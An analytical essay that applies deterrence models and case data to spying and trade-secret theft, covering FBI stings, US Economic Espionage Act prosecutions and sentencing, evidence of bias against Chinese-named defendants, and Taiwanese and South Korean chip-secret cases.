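A sting changes a would-be seller's bet in a way that a longer sentence does not, because it puts the buyer in doubt. Take a seller who expects to gain *b* and faces a penalty *F*, with a probability *p* of capture if the buyer is real. Suppose that a fraction *s* of apparent buyers are undercover agents, who always make an arrest and recover the money. Selling then pays only when

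(1 − *s*) × (*b* − *pF*) > *s* × *F*.

If *b* is $200,000, *p* is one in ten and a seller considers the penalty as bad as losing $1 million, the seller gains $100,000 on average by selling to a genuine buyer. If one buyer in ten is fake, the expected gain from genuine buyers falls to $90,000, which is less than the expected loss of $100,000 from fake ones. The offer is then no longer worth making, because the seller is more likely to suffer the same penalty.

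The argument is weak because it depends on sellers taking seriously the possibility that a buyer is an undercover agent. Jonathan Toebbe was wary at first, but a signal in a window overcame his doubts. Cavanagh's case had been public for 35 years when Toebbe mailed his package.

Stings also catch only certain kinds of spy. Herbig found that 60 per cent of the Americans who began spying after 1990 were volunteers, and that volunteers most commonly started by contacting a foreign embassy. The FBI can set up a sting against such a volunteer if it is watching the embassy or the embassy's government reports the approach. It had no such chance with Bell, whom Zacharski had befriended, or with Gowadia, whose Chinese clients wanted what he was selling. Three-quarters of the offenders who began after 1990 passed information before anyone stopped them. Herbig's figures cover all kinds of espionage.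 They include only known offenders, so the true share who succeeded is probably higher.

### Attempts after the life sentences

Harper received a life sentence in May 1984 and Cavanagh received one a year later. John Walker, the navy communications specialist, was arrested in May 1985 and later sentenced to life too. Yet Aldrich Ames volunteered to the KGB in April 1985, and Robert Hanssen resumed spying that October. In October 1988 David Boone, an army analyst working for the NSA, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington. He sold secrets for about three years, and the FBI caught him only in 1998, when an agent posing as a Russian officer renewed contact. He was sentenced to 24 years and four months.

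These three men were subject to the same espionage laws and almost certainly knew about the trials, though none of them sold aircraft designs. Their cases show that life sentences did not stop every well-informed American from spying. Longer sentences also do not explain the early capture of the Toebbes, since the FBI had caught Cavanagh just as early, before any of the life terms of 1985.

China also kept seeking American military secrets after Mak and Gowadia went to prison. Between 2008 and 2014 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, helped hackers steal American aircraft data, which did not require an engineer willing to travel to China. Chinese officers continued to recruit Americans as well. In April 2025 Korbein Schultz, an army intelligence analyst, received seven years in prison for selling military documents, some of them about fighter aircraft and missiles, to a contact in China. In January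 2026 Jinchao Wei, a navy sailor, received 16 years and eight months for selling a Chinese officer technical manuals for American warships, according to Canyon News' *Former US Navy Sailor Sentenced For Espionage* (2026).

Recruiters can receive lighter sentences than the people they recruit. Liren Lai and Yuance Chen, who worked for China's intelligence service and tried to recruit American military personnel, were each sentenced to 30 months in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Two Men Sentenced to 30 Months in U.S. China Intelligence Case*. Another case followed in November, when a serving soldier admitted conspiring to pass classified defence information to recipients connected to China, as Miller (2026) reports in *Active-duty Army sergeant pleads guilty in China-linked intelligence case*.

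The FBI has also kept using stings. It spent months exchanging emails with John Rowe, a defence contractor's former test engineer who believed he was writing to a Russian agent. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) announced that he had been sentenced to more than ten years for attempted espionage. Custody cut off his access to new secrets, but while in jail awaiting trial he disclosed the same classified Air Force information again, from memory, to relatives and an associate on prison telephones that he should have known were recorded.

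Chenguang Gong received a much lighter sentence for technology at least as sensitive. Gong, an engineer, copied his employer's blueprints for infrared sensors, including some for space systems that detect nuclear missile launches and track hypersonic missiles. Investigators found some of the files on storage devices at his temporary home. Prosecutors charged him with stealing trade secrets, not with espionage. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* reports a 46-month prison term and a $100,000 fine.

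## The US Economic Espionage Act in practice

Congress passed the Economic Espionage Act, the law prosecutors used against Chenguang Gong, in October 1996. Before then, only one narrow federal statute dealt directly with stolen trade secrets, and it applied to government employees. A company could sue a thief, but federal prosecutors had turned down cases even when employees tried to sell secrets to foreign governments, according to Bloomberg Law's *An Analysis of Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (2012), a survey of the first 124 cases under the Act. France was a particular worry at the time, because the head of its secret service was blunt about wanting American economic secrets (Fang and Li, *Red Scare?*, 2021). The House Judiciary Committee argued that threats to the country's economic interests also threatened its security.

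### Two offences with different burdens of proof

Under the Act, a trade secret is information that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect and that has economic value because others do not know it. Both offences cover stealing, copying and knowingly receiving such information. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) sets out how they differ:

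| | Economic espionage (section 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended beneficiary | A foreign government, its agent or a body it controls | Anyone except the owner |
| Kind of benefit | Economic, strategic, tactical or reputational | Economic |
| Harm to the owner | Prosecutors need not prove intent | The thief must intend it or know it will follow |
| Link to commerce | None needed | The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce |
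| Maximum prison term | 15 years | 10 years |
| Maximum fine for an individual | $5 million, or twice the gain or loss | $250,000, or twice the gain or loss |
| Approval to charge | Senior Justice Department officials | None needed |

Attempts carry the same maximum penalty as completed thefts. In an attempt case, the information need not be a real trade secret as long as the defendant believes it is, so the FBI can run stings without risking real secrets.

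Prosecutors rarely use section 1831, even though it seems the natural charge when a foreign state is behind the theft. *§ 5.04 Prosecutions Under the EEA* (2020), a chapter in a legal reference work, counts 18 prosecutions under section 1831 and 188 under section 1832 by the end of 2019.

The main obstacle to an economic espionage conviction is proving who was meant to benefit. When the recipient is a company, prosecutors must show that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or directs it. Hanjuan Jin, an engineer at Motorola, looked for work with a Chinese company while on medical leave. On her first day back she downloaded thousands of confidential documents, which officers at a Chicago airport found only because she gave evasive answers about how much cash she was carrying. In 2012 a judge convicted her of stealing trade secrets and sentenced her to four years, but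 acquitted her of economic espionage. Her new employer developed technology for the Chinese military, but the judge found too little evidence that she meant to help the Chinese government, because the system the military wanted was more advanced than Motorola's and incompatible with it.

Prosecutors also had little reason to attempt the harder charge. Bloomberg Law notes that the two offences led to similar recommended sentences. It adds that investigators who found a link to a foreign state might have to hand the case to counterintelligence colleagues and lose a prosecution that counted towards their office's funding. That explanation is plausible, but the survey has no data to support it.

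### How financial loss sets the sentence

A defendant under the Economic Espionage Act starts at offence level 6, because the federal sentencing guidelines group the offence with theft and fraud, whereas the lawyers in the Toebbe case started from level 37. Intending to benefit a foreign government adds four levels, and the resulting total must be at least 14. Using sophisticated methods adds two levels, as does abusing a position of trust. The victim's financial loss can add up to 30.

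Lifhits (2024), in *Sentencing Economic Espionage in an Era of Great Power Competition*, describes a case that shows how much the loss matters. Yihao Pu copied trading algorithms from financial firms, and evidence suggested that he planned to start a hedge fund in China. The trial court put the intended loss at $12 million, the estimated cost of developing the files, which added 20 levels. For a first offender, the resulting range corresponds to level 29, so everything else in the case came to nine:

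9 + 20 = 29, or 87 to 108 months.

Without the loss, Pu's offense level would have been 9, which carried a range of 4 to 10 months. The judge thought the range with the loss included was too harsh, partly because he saw no larger scheme to use the files, and gave Pu 36 months. In 2016 an appeals court threw out the loss calculation because prosecutors had not shown that Pu wanted the firms to lose what the files had cost to develop. Both sides then agreed that there was no loss, and Pu's sentence fell to 18 months.

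Adjusting the guidelines for inflation can also shorten the recommended sentence. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raised the loss thresholds to keep up with prices, effective 1 November 2026. Under the new thresholds, a $12 million loss adds 18 levels, which would put Pu's original calculation at level 27, or 70 to 87 months. The change applies to theft and fraud generally and does not reflect how dangerous a stolen secret might be.

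Loss suits burglary better than copying, because a company whose files someone has copied still has the files. Courts therefore often ask how much loss the thief intended, and since 2015 the guidelines have counted only harm that the defendant purposely sought to inflict. The results vary widely:

| Defendant | Secret | Loss used by the trial court | Recommended months | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
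| Yu Xue | Drug research at GlaxoSmithKline | None; prosecutors claimed over $550 million | Not reported | 8 months |
| Shan Shi | Foam for deep-sea drilling, with military uses | $1 million | 78–97 | 16 months |
| Haitao Xiang | Monsanto farming algorithms | None | 10–16 | 29 months |
| Xiaorong You | Coatings for drink cans | $121.8 million | 324–405 | 168 months, later overturned |

The trial court calculated the loss figure for You by assuming that the planned Chinese company would win every sale to Chinese-owned can makers for seven years, at $17.4 million a year. An appeals court rejected the figure in 2023 because the market estimates were speculative and the calculation used sales instead of profits. Shi had marketed his foam to the Chinese military, yet he received about a tenth of You's sentence.

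The guidelines are advisory, and judges often go below them because they distrust the loss figure or see no actual loss. Shi's judge gave both reasons. Xiang's judge, however, called the recommended range considerably lower than it should be. The choice of charge already makes the penalty hard to predict, and such disagreements make it harder.

Lifhits argues that these sentences ignore national security. She quotes a judge who said in 2018 that "the vast, vast majority" of people sentenced under the statute received between zero and 24 months. Bloomberg Law's figures support this, with 38 per cent of the first 81 people sentenced spending no time in prison. Lifhits proposes moving the offence into the guidelines' national defence chapter, starting at about level 20 and adding roughly ten levels for helping a foreign government, with further levels for sectors that Beijing has made a priority.

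Her plan would make sentences longer and easier to predict, but it would not raise the chance of capture, which research on ordinary crime suggests matters more for deterrence. One list of sectors she considers includes railway equipment and farm machinery, so the extra levels could apply to many thefts with little military importance.

### Chung and Liew

Two defendants received sentences closer to those for classic espionage. Dongfan Chung, the aerospace engineer whom investigators found through Chi Mak's papers, had offered his services to a Chinese institute in 1979, seventeen years before Congress passed the Act. FBI agents found more than 300,000 pages from Boeing and Rockwell at his house, covering the space shuttle, the Delta IV rocket and several military aircraft. A judge convicted him in 2009 and then sentenced him to 188 months in prison. Bloomberg Law describes the term as an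 outlier because it was based mainly on a separate conviction for acting as an unregistered foreign agent.

Walter Liew sold DuPont's process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint. DuPont had protected the process for more than 50 years, partly by letting most employees know only parts of it. Liew hired several former employees who knew different parts. Prosecutors said his company received more than $12 million from a subsidiary of Pangang Group, a Chinese company with government ties. In 2014 a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The court found no reliable way to estimate DuPont's loss, so it used the payments to Liew's company in setting the sentence.

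Prosecutors used Chung's offer of help and Liew's payments to prove a connection to the Chinese state, which they could not do in Jin's case. The sentences did not reflect the strategic value of the secrets, since Liew's sentence for stealing paint pigment technology was almost as long as Chung's for stealing space and military technology. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, received a longer sentence than either of them in 2022, at 20 years.

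### Chinese defendants and the evidence of bias

*Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (Kim 2018) examined court records from 136 cases filed between 1997 and 2015, with 187 individual defendants. Court files rarely state ethnicity, so Kim inferred it from names and checked unclear ones in news reports and other sources. Defendants with Chinese names made up 17 per cent of defendants before 2009 and 52 per cent afterwards. When convicted, they received average sentences of 25 months, compared with 11 months for those with Western names. Among those convicted, 21 per cent of the Chinese-named group received probation alone, compared with nearly half of the Western-named group.

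Kim could not see the confidential sentencing reports that judges use, so he could not tell whether the two groups had committed equally serious crimes. Some of the gap probably comes from the sentencing guidelines, which add two offense levels for sending a secret abroad and four for helping a foreign government. In Fang and Li's data, people with Chinese names made up 75 per cent of defendants in cases where the theft allegedly benefited China, but only 10 per cent in cases where it benefited American firms.

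Kim also found that 21 per cent of Chinese-named defendants were "possibly innocent", compared with 11 per cent of those with Western names. Kim applied this label to people who were acquitted, had all their charges dropped, or pleaded guilty only to making false statements. The Chinese figure is based on just ten people, and prosecutors may have dropped some charges in return for testimony. But Kim counted four Chinese fugitives as guilty, which lowered the figure.

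Fang and Li tested for prejudice using 253 cases from 1996 to June 2021, which involved 419 defendants, including 35 companies. If prosecutors accept weaker evidence against one group, more of that group's cases should fail. Among closed cases, 30 of 99 Chinese-named defendants (30 per cent) were acquitted or had their cases dismissed, compared with 39 of the 215 others (18 per cent). SCCEI's *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, adds that Chinese-named defendants faced 2.6 more counts on average and that those sent to prison received terms about a year longer.

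Average failure rates can mislead if evidence is usually stronger against one group than another. Fang and Li deal with this problem by using a model in which prosecutors and potential spies respond to each other. Let *P* be the share of suspects in a group who are guilty, and *t* the cost of prosecuting one of them, measured against a conviction worth 1. Prosecuting a suspect then yields, on average,

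*P* × (1 − *t*) + (1 − *P*) × (−*t*) = *P* − *t*.

Prosecutors bring more cases when *P* is above *t*, which deters potential spies, and fewer when it is below *t*, which makes spying more attractive. In equilibrium *P* = *t*, so a lower conviction rate for Chinese defendants would mean that prosecutors set a lower bar for charging them.

The model therefore assumes that prosecutions deter. If potential spies largely ignore the risk, *P* need not settle at *t*, and the gap could have another cause. But Fang and Li found the same pattern when they looked only at borderline cases, so their result depends less on the model.

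The comparison leaves out the 33 fugitives, 24 of whom had Chinese names. Counting every fugitive as guilty would reduce the gap from 12 percentage points to seven. Fang and Li object that flight does not prove guilt, and point to Ellen Chen Yeh, a former Texas Instruments employee who stayed in China for years after her indictment. She returned in 2013 to stand trial, and a jury acquitted her.

The model also treats every conviction as equally valuable, but President Obama promised in 2013 to do more against Chinese espionage. A department that valued China-related convictions more highly would accept weaker cases to get them, even if none of its prosecutors disliked Chinese people. The data give good reason to think that prosecutors charged some Chinese defendants on thin evidence, but do not clearly show why.

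### The China Initiative

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative on 1 November 2018, the day prosecutors announced charges over memory-chip secrets stolen from Micron. Ryan Fayhee, a former espionage prosecutor, told The Washington Times (2019) that the Justice Department was putting more resources into such cases and coordinating them better. In August 2020 the department reported that about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged a benefit to the Chinese state.

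The government's campaign against Chinese espionage covered much more than stolen secrets. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Department of Justice China-Related Cases for Economic Espionage & Criminal Behavior* (2020) lists trade secret theft alongside visa and wire fraud. Some of the best-known defendants were university researchers whom prosecutors accused of hiding Chinese affiliations but not of stealing anything. The 2021 trial of Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, ended in a hung jury, and a judge then acquitted him. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

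Matthew Olsen, who headed the department's national security division, ended the initiative the following month. He said that grouping cases under one country's name had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. He also said that the prosecutors had acted on real security concerns and that he had seen no sign of bias in their decisions. Prosecutions involving China continued under a broader programme that also covered other hostile states.

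Similar complaints began well before the initiative. In early 2016 the department told members of Congress that prosecutors and the FBI had given assurances that ethnicity played no part in two failed cases. Its defenders argued that Chinese agencies and companies deliberately approach people of Chinese descent, so more of them end up in court. Lifhits agrees that Beijing especially targets the diaspora, but adds that its recruitment programmes also seek out other scientists. Such targeting could explain why the FBI investigates more Chinese Americans, but it does not justify charging someone before checking whether the information was secret.

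In May 2015 a dozen armed FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, at his home for allegedly sending China the design of a secret device called a pocket heater. The plans he had emailed showed a different device, whose patent was public. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later, but by then the university had put him on leave and removed him as head of his department.

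Prosecutors accused Sherry Chen of stealing government data on flood patterns. She lost her job even though they dropped every charge. One charge was that she had told investigators she last saw a former classmate in 2011, when it was actually 2012. In an earlier case, in 1999, prosecutors charged the nuclear physicist Wen Ho Lee with 59 counts over suspected theft of nuclear weapons designs. He spent nine months in solitary confinement, pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling data and went free the same day.

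Wrongful charges also weaken deterrence. Suppose that a guilty scientist faces a probability *p* of punishment and an innocent one a probability *i*. Staying honest then reduces the expected penalty by only

(*p* − *i*) × *F*.

In this calculation, *F* includes the disgrace of arrest, which Xi suffered without standing trial. Kim warns that prosecuting people for small errors in interviews also discourages loyal scientists from talking to investigators. If they keep silent, real spies become harder to find, which lowers *p*.

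### Convictions since 2020 and the evidence on deterrence

Few people have been convicted under section 1831, though most published counts cover charges rather than convictions. Fang and Li found 49 defendants charged with economic espionage by June 2021, and some, like Jin, were acquitted. Those convicted since 2020 include You, Xu Yanjun and Xiang, and the Justice Department (2025) announced that a jury in New York state had convicted a fibre-laser expert.

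Judges can also overturn convictions, which lowers the total. The Justice Department (2026) announced in January that a jury had found the former Google engineer Linwei Ding guilty of economic espionage and of stealing AI secrets. In August a judge threw out his seven economic espionage convictions. Ritti (2026), in *Congress takes aim at familiar foil in US economic espionage prosecutions*, reports that nearly three decades of cases show how hard economic espionage is to prove.

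Prosecutions under the whole Act have also been rare. The yearly counts in *§ 5.04 Prosecutions Under the EEA* peak at 16 in 2002 and fall to nine in 2019. That was the first full year of the China Initiative, so the initiative did not immediately produce more cases under the Act. TRAC, a research organisation that tracks federal enforcement, recorded six prosecutions and three convictions under section 1832 in the 2026 fiscal year by about August.

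Bloomberg Law concludes that a law used so rarely is unlikely to deter anyone. By 2012, more than half of US federal prosecutors' offices had never brought a case under it. Companies often kept quiet about thefts for fear of bad publicity, and prosecutors tended to avoid complicated technical cases when the victim could sue instead. The survey recommends bringing many more cases before lengthening sentences.

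The low number of prosecutions is unlikely to mean that few people steal secrets. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a think-tank report that calls for a tougher American response, describes a continuing Chinese campaign of hacking, insider theft and technology transfer disguised as collaboration. The Act clearly has not stopped such theft, though nobody knows how much more there would have been without it.

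Ordinary employees are probably the people most likely to be deterred by the Act. Insiders made up more than 90 per cent of the defendants in Bloomberg Law's survey, and many took the files shortly before they left their jobs. Where the motive was known, about 70 per cent wanted to start a company or use the material at a new employer that knew nothing about it. These people had careers to lose, and companies could raise their chance of getting caught by checking what departing staff have downloaded, without any change in the law.

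Congress has focused on changing the law. A 2025 House bill, the *Foreign Adversary Federal Offense Act of 2025*, proposed mandatory minimum sentences for economic espionage on behalf of foreign adversaries. A 2026 bill described by the House Select Committee on China would remove the need to prove that a Chinese company is under state control. The second bill would do more to raise the chance of a conviction for economic espionage, and might have changed the outcome for Jin. But she went to prison anyway, and prosecutors can already win substantial sentences for trade secret theft. In February 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced an 87-month term for a defence contractor's former general manager who had sold trade secrets.

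## Chip secrets in Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced processors, and South Korea makes most of its memory chips. Both sharply raised their penalties for stealing chip secrets in the 2020s. If longer sentences deter theft, it should have become rarer afterwards. Many of the thieves were engineers moving to better-paid jobs, and it is often unclear whether a foreign government had asked for what they took.

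### Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

Taiwan toughened its law after Chinese competitors stole secrets from several of its technology companies, according to the legal guide *Venture Capital 2025* (Mao, Yu and Chiang, 2025). A theft in Taiwan from Micron, an American memory chip maker, shows how little effect the older penalties could have.

In 2015 Stephen Chen, the head of Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary, left for UMC, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker. The next year UMC agreed to develop memory technology for Fujian Jinhua, a new Chinese company partly financed by the Fujian provincial government. Chen hired engineers from Micron, and one of them, Kenny Wang, copied more than 900 of its files before he left. Chen later became Jinhua's president.

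Taiwanese investigators searched UMC in February 2017. In June 2020 a court sentenced three UMC employees to between four and a half and six and a half years in prison, and fined the company NT$100 million, then about $3.4 million. UMC settled with Micron in 2021. In January 2022 an appeal court cut the fine to NT$20 million, acquitted one employee and reduced the other two sentences to a year or less.

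In 2018 the US Justice Department charged UMC, Jinhua and three men, including Chen and Wang, with offences that included economic espionage. In October 2020 UMC pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft, and prosecutors dropped the other charges against it. UMC agreed to help prosecute Jinhua and to pay a $60 million fine, about 1 per cent of its revenue that year. The three men never stood trial in the United States. In February 2024 a judge in San Francisco acquitted Jinhua after a trial because prosecutors had not proved their case.

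By then Jinhua had suffered far more than UMC. In October 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying Jinhua without a licence. Jinhua lost access to essential equipment, UMC stopped work on the project, and plans for mass production stalled. The penalty fell on the company that wanted the technology, and it took effect within days. It also required much less proof than a criminal conviction, so the department could impose it on a company that a court later found not guilty.

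It is unclear from the case how far the Chinese state was involved. Public money financed Jinhua, and Beijing had made memory chips an industrial priority, so the state stood to gain. But Chen and his engineers also had a contract to fulfil, and could have taken Micron's files without any official asking for them.

### Taiwan's economic espionage offence

Before the new law, the heaviest punishment in Taiwan for stealing a trade secret was one to ten years in prison, according to the law firm Jones Day (2023). In May 2022 the legislature amended the National Security Act to protect "national core key technologies", meaning those whose loss would seriously damage Taiwan's security, competitiveness or economy. The text of the Act, in 全國法規資料庫's *國家安全法* (2022), contains two new offences:

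- Economic espionage means taking, using or leaking such a secret for China, Hong Kong, Macau, another foreign state or a hostile force, or for an organisation that one of them controls. It carries five to 12 years in prison and a possible fine of up to NT$100 million.
- Extraterritorial use means doing the same things with the intention that someone will use the secret outside Taiwan, whoever benefits. It carries three to ten years and a possible fine of up to NT$50 million.

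The two offences differ much as sections 1831 and 1832 do in American law. An employer also faces a fine for an employee's crime unless it did its best to prevent the crime. The same Act allows at most seven years in prison for passing official secrets to China. A Taipei Times (2023) editorial criticised this imbalance.

Taiwan's law offers leniency to offenders who surrender, a way out that the American spies in Project Slammer could not find. A court may reduce or waive the punishment of anyone who surrenders, and must waive it if the surrender exposes accomplices or prevents serious harm. Offenders who confess throughout the investigation and trial can also receive shorter sentences.

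Trials begin in the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court, whose judges specialise in such disputes. The legislature also tried to limit opportunities for theft by banning employees in key industries from travelling to China without permission, the Taipei Times (2022) reported.

The new offences could not be enforced for the first year and a half because the government had not yet said which technologies they covered. They took effect in December 2023, after officials published a list of 22 technologies, as Chung reports in *Economic spies may face up to 12 years in prison*. One entry covers the manufacture of chips at 14 nanometres and below.

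### The TSMC case

The first convictions under the new provisions concerned the "2-nanometre" process, the newest generation of manufacturing at TSMC, the world's leading maker of advanced chips. Chen Li-ming had been an engineer at TSMC before he joined the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company, makes etching machines, which cut patterns into chips, and wanted to sell more of them to TSMC.

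From the second half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, Chen repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information about how etching machines performed in TSMC's factories. According to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026), he photographed the material so that Tokyo Electron could improve its machines and win orders.

TSMC's internal monitoring detected unusual access to its files, and the company reported it on 8 July 2025. Investigators conducted searches and interviews later that month, and prosecutors charged Chen and two TSMC engineers in August. They then found more TSMC secrets in Tokyo Electron's storage. In January 2026 they charged another TSMC engineer and a Tokyo Electron employee, and brought further charges against Chen and the subsidiary. The court convicted all the defendants on 27 April.

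| Defendant | Part in the case | Sentence | What influenced the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Obtained the secrets for Tokyo Electron | 10 years | Committed five offences, but identified Chen Wei-chieh |
| Chen Wei-chieh | Supplied files on a newer, 14-angstrom process | 6 years | Made only a partial admission, and TSMC did not forgive him |
| Wu Ping-chun | Supplied etching data | 3 years | Confessed, and TSMC forgave him |
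| Ko Yi-ping | Supplied etching data | 2 years | Confessed, and TSMC forgave him |
| Lu Yi-yin | Deleted images of the files | 10 months, suspended | Reported the matter to Tokyo Electron and confessed |
| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Failed to supervise Chen Li-ming | NT$150 million fine, suspended | Cooperated and settled with TSMC |

Bruyas (2026) gives the reasons for the sentences in *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan*. Tokyo Electron Taiwan had to pay TSMC NT$100 million and the treasury NT$50 million to keep its fine suspended. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that on 30 July the Supreme Court rejected appeals by the two men with the longest sentences. Lu's appeal was still pending.

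Cooperation made a large difference to the sentences. Prosecutors had sought nine years for Wu and seven for Ko. Ko received two years, which was below the three-year minimum for his offence, extraterritorial use, as the list of charges in 謝 (2026), *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞*, shows. The case took less than 13 months from TSMC's complaint to the Supreme Court's ruling, whereas Gowadia was sentenced more than five years after his arrest.

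The court convicted nobody of economic espionage. The presiding judge said Chen's main aim was to "improve his personal work performance", Newsday reported. TSMC told the court that its secrets had gone no further than Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary and its Japanese parent. The parent denied any organisational involvement, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the Japanese government wanted the information. The law was passed largely because of China, but its first convictions came in a commercial case involving a Japanese supplier.

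Tokyo Electron paid the equivalent of about $4.8 million, less than the group's average sales over three hours. It also kept TSMC as a customer. In June 2026 TSMC's chairman told shareholders that Tokyo Electron was still an excellent supplier, according to DIGITIMES's *日本熊本二廠2028年投產目標不變 魏哲家強調TEL仍是台積電優秀供應商* (2026). As in state espionage, the people who supplied the secrets were punished much more heavily than the organisation that received them.

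Chen kept asking for secrets for more than a year after the new offences took effect, so the threat of a long sentence did not stop him or the engineers who helped him. But employees deciding whether to help him had not yet seen anyone go to prison under those provisions. TIPLO's *Criminal Cases Finalized by the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court*, a table of official court figures, lists no completed first-instance trials under the National Security Act through 2025.

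Taiwan has also applied the law to the case of a senior TSMC executive who left in July 2025 and joined Intel, a competitor. The authorities said the move could threaten national security, according to The New York Times' *Taiwan Invokes National Security Law to Protect TSMC Trade Secrets* (2025). Intel said it had no reason to believe the accusations had merit.

### South Korea's rising penalties

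South Korea's main law in this area, the industrial-technology protection act, dates from 2006. The government designates "national core technologies", which include important methods of making memory chips, and gives them more protection than other industrial technology. Since 2020, anyone who leaks one for use abroad has faced at least three years in prison.

Courts had often been lenient. Asia Economy's *Industrial Technology Crime Acquittal Rate at 35%* describes a review, commissioned by a business federation, of 81 trials under the act between 2017 and 2021. About 35 per cent ended in acquittal, and most convictions led to a suspended sentence or a fine instead of prison.

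In July 2024, South Korea's new sentencing guidelines raised the recommended maximum for leaking a national core technology abroad to 18 years. The maximum for other industrial technology rose from nine years to 15. Judges were also supposed to give less weight to a clean record when deciding whether to suspend a sentence, which mattered because engineers rarely have previous convictions.

A tougher version of the act followed in July 2025. Fines for leaking industrial technology abroad can now reach 3 billion won, about $2 million, and courts can award victims five times their losses instead of three, according to Financial News. Prosecutors previously had to prove that the defendant's purpose was to have the technology used abroad, but now they only have to prove that the defendant knew it would be.

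That change could matter more than the longer sentences. Suppose that courts acquit 35 per cent of defendants and that easier proof lowers the figure to 10 per cent. The chance that a trial ends in conviction then rises from 65 to 90 per cent:

0.90 / 0.65 ≈ 1.38.

In Becker's model, the additional convictions raise the average penalty for people who reach trial by as much as making every sentence 38 per cent longer would. This is a real gain only if the additional people convicted are guilty.

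The criminal code's espionage article is harsher still, with a minimum sentence of seven years and a maximum of death. It long applied only to spying for an "enemy state", which in practice meant North Korea, so an engineer who gave chip secrets to China could not be charged under it. Lawmakers have pressed to extend the article to all foreign countries, but an extension would cover only later offences, so it cannot explain the number of leaks police found up to 2025.

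### Former Samsung and SK Hynix staff

The best-known Korean cases involve former employees of Samsung and SK Hynix, the country's two large memory-chip makers. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager surnamed Kim to seven years in prison for taking the company's 18-nanometre memory process to CXMT, a Chinese competitor. In December 2025 prosecutors charged ten more people over leaks to CXMT. They said one former Samsung researcher had copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand.

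Police arrested another man, a former executive of both Korean companies, in September 2024. They accused him of using Samsung's 20-nanometre process at Chengdu Gaozhen, a chipmaker he had founded with money from the Chinese city of Chengdu. In a smaller case, a Chinese employee of SK Hynix printed thousands of pages of technical material shortly before leaving for a job at Huawei, a Chinese technology company. A trial court sentenced the employee to 18 months in November 2024.

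Most of this happened before the 2024 guidelines, and Kim had moved to CXMT in 2016, so these cases cannot show whether the new penalties deter theft. More recently, in May 2025, police caught four former employees of an SK Hynix supplier. Bizhankook's *The Culprit is an Insider* (2026) reports that they were trying to take data out of the country on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that AI processors need.

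Commercial poaching is hard to distinguish from state direction in these cases. Local governments in China helped finance both CXMT and Chengdu Gaozhen, but they also invest in many ordinary businesses. High salary offers fit either explanation. Hiring a competitor's engineers is normal and usually legal, and much of what they bring is skill they learned on the job. Korean police have frozen about 2.3 billion won in suspected proceeds from people who took commissions for recruiting chip specialists to work abroad. The commissions show that there is demand for these engineers, but not who is ultimately behind it.

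### Whether leaks fell

The clearest official figures count cases investigators found. Taiwan's figures cover every kind of trade secret and come from TIPO's *IP Infringement Cases Found by the Bureau of Investigation, Ministry of Justice* and earlier tables in the same series. South Korea's figures count police cases of technology leaked abroad.

| Year | Taiwan: trade-secret cases | Taiwan: people involved | South Korea: overseas leaks |
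|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 26 | 76 | 9 |
| 2022 | 20 | 45 | 12 |
| 2023 | 18 | 32 | 22 |
| 2024 | 25 | 58 | 27 |
| 2025 | 26 | 62 | 33 |

Taiwan's total fell after the legislature passed the new penalties, but rose again once they took effect. If the penalties themselves were deterring people, one would expect the opposite. The announcement might have frightened some employees, who then relaxed when nothing happened. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, since the numbers are small and most trade secrets are not core technologies.

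South Korean police found more overseas leaks every year from 2021 to 2025, and the 2025 total was about 3.7 times the 2021 total. The actual number of leaks could have fallen only if the share that police detected grew by more than that. But the 2021 total was low, which exaggerates the rise. Lee's *Police Launch Special Crackdown on 'Industrial Technology Overseas Leakage Offenders'* gives figures that imply an average of about 15 overseas cases a year over the five years to 2020, and the 2025 total was a little over twice that.

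Police were looking harder for leaks. They ran special crackdowns in 2021, 2022 and 2023, and in 2023 they began assigning investigators to particular technologies, according to Asia Economy's *Police Seize Record Number of Overseas Technology Leaks This Year*. Another crackdown, lasting 100 days, began in July 2025, the month the tougher law took effect. Police caught 378 people that year for domestic and overseas leaks, 105 of them in that crackdown. Because the new law and the extra policing began together, it is impossible to separate their effects using the 2025 figures.

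China received 20 of the 27 overseas leaks in 2024 and 18 of the 33 in 2025, when more went to Vietnam and Indonesia than the year before. Police record where the technology went, but this is only weak evidence of whether a state asked for it. Small and medium-sized companies were the victims in 87 per cent of all cases in 2025, so the famous thefts from Samsung and SK Hynix are not typical.

One set of figures is consistent with deterrence. The government counted nine leaks of national core technology abroad in 2020 and ten in 2021. Bizhankook reports a total of 33 from 2020 to June 2025, which leaves 14 for the last three and a half years, or about four a year. Over the same period, leaks of all industrial technology stayed at around 19 a year. Thieves may have avoided technologies whose theft carried a three-year minimum sentence, but recent thefts may also not have come to light yet.

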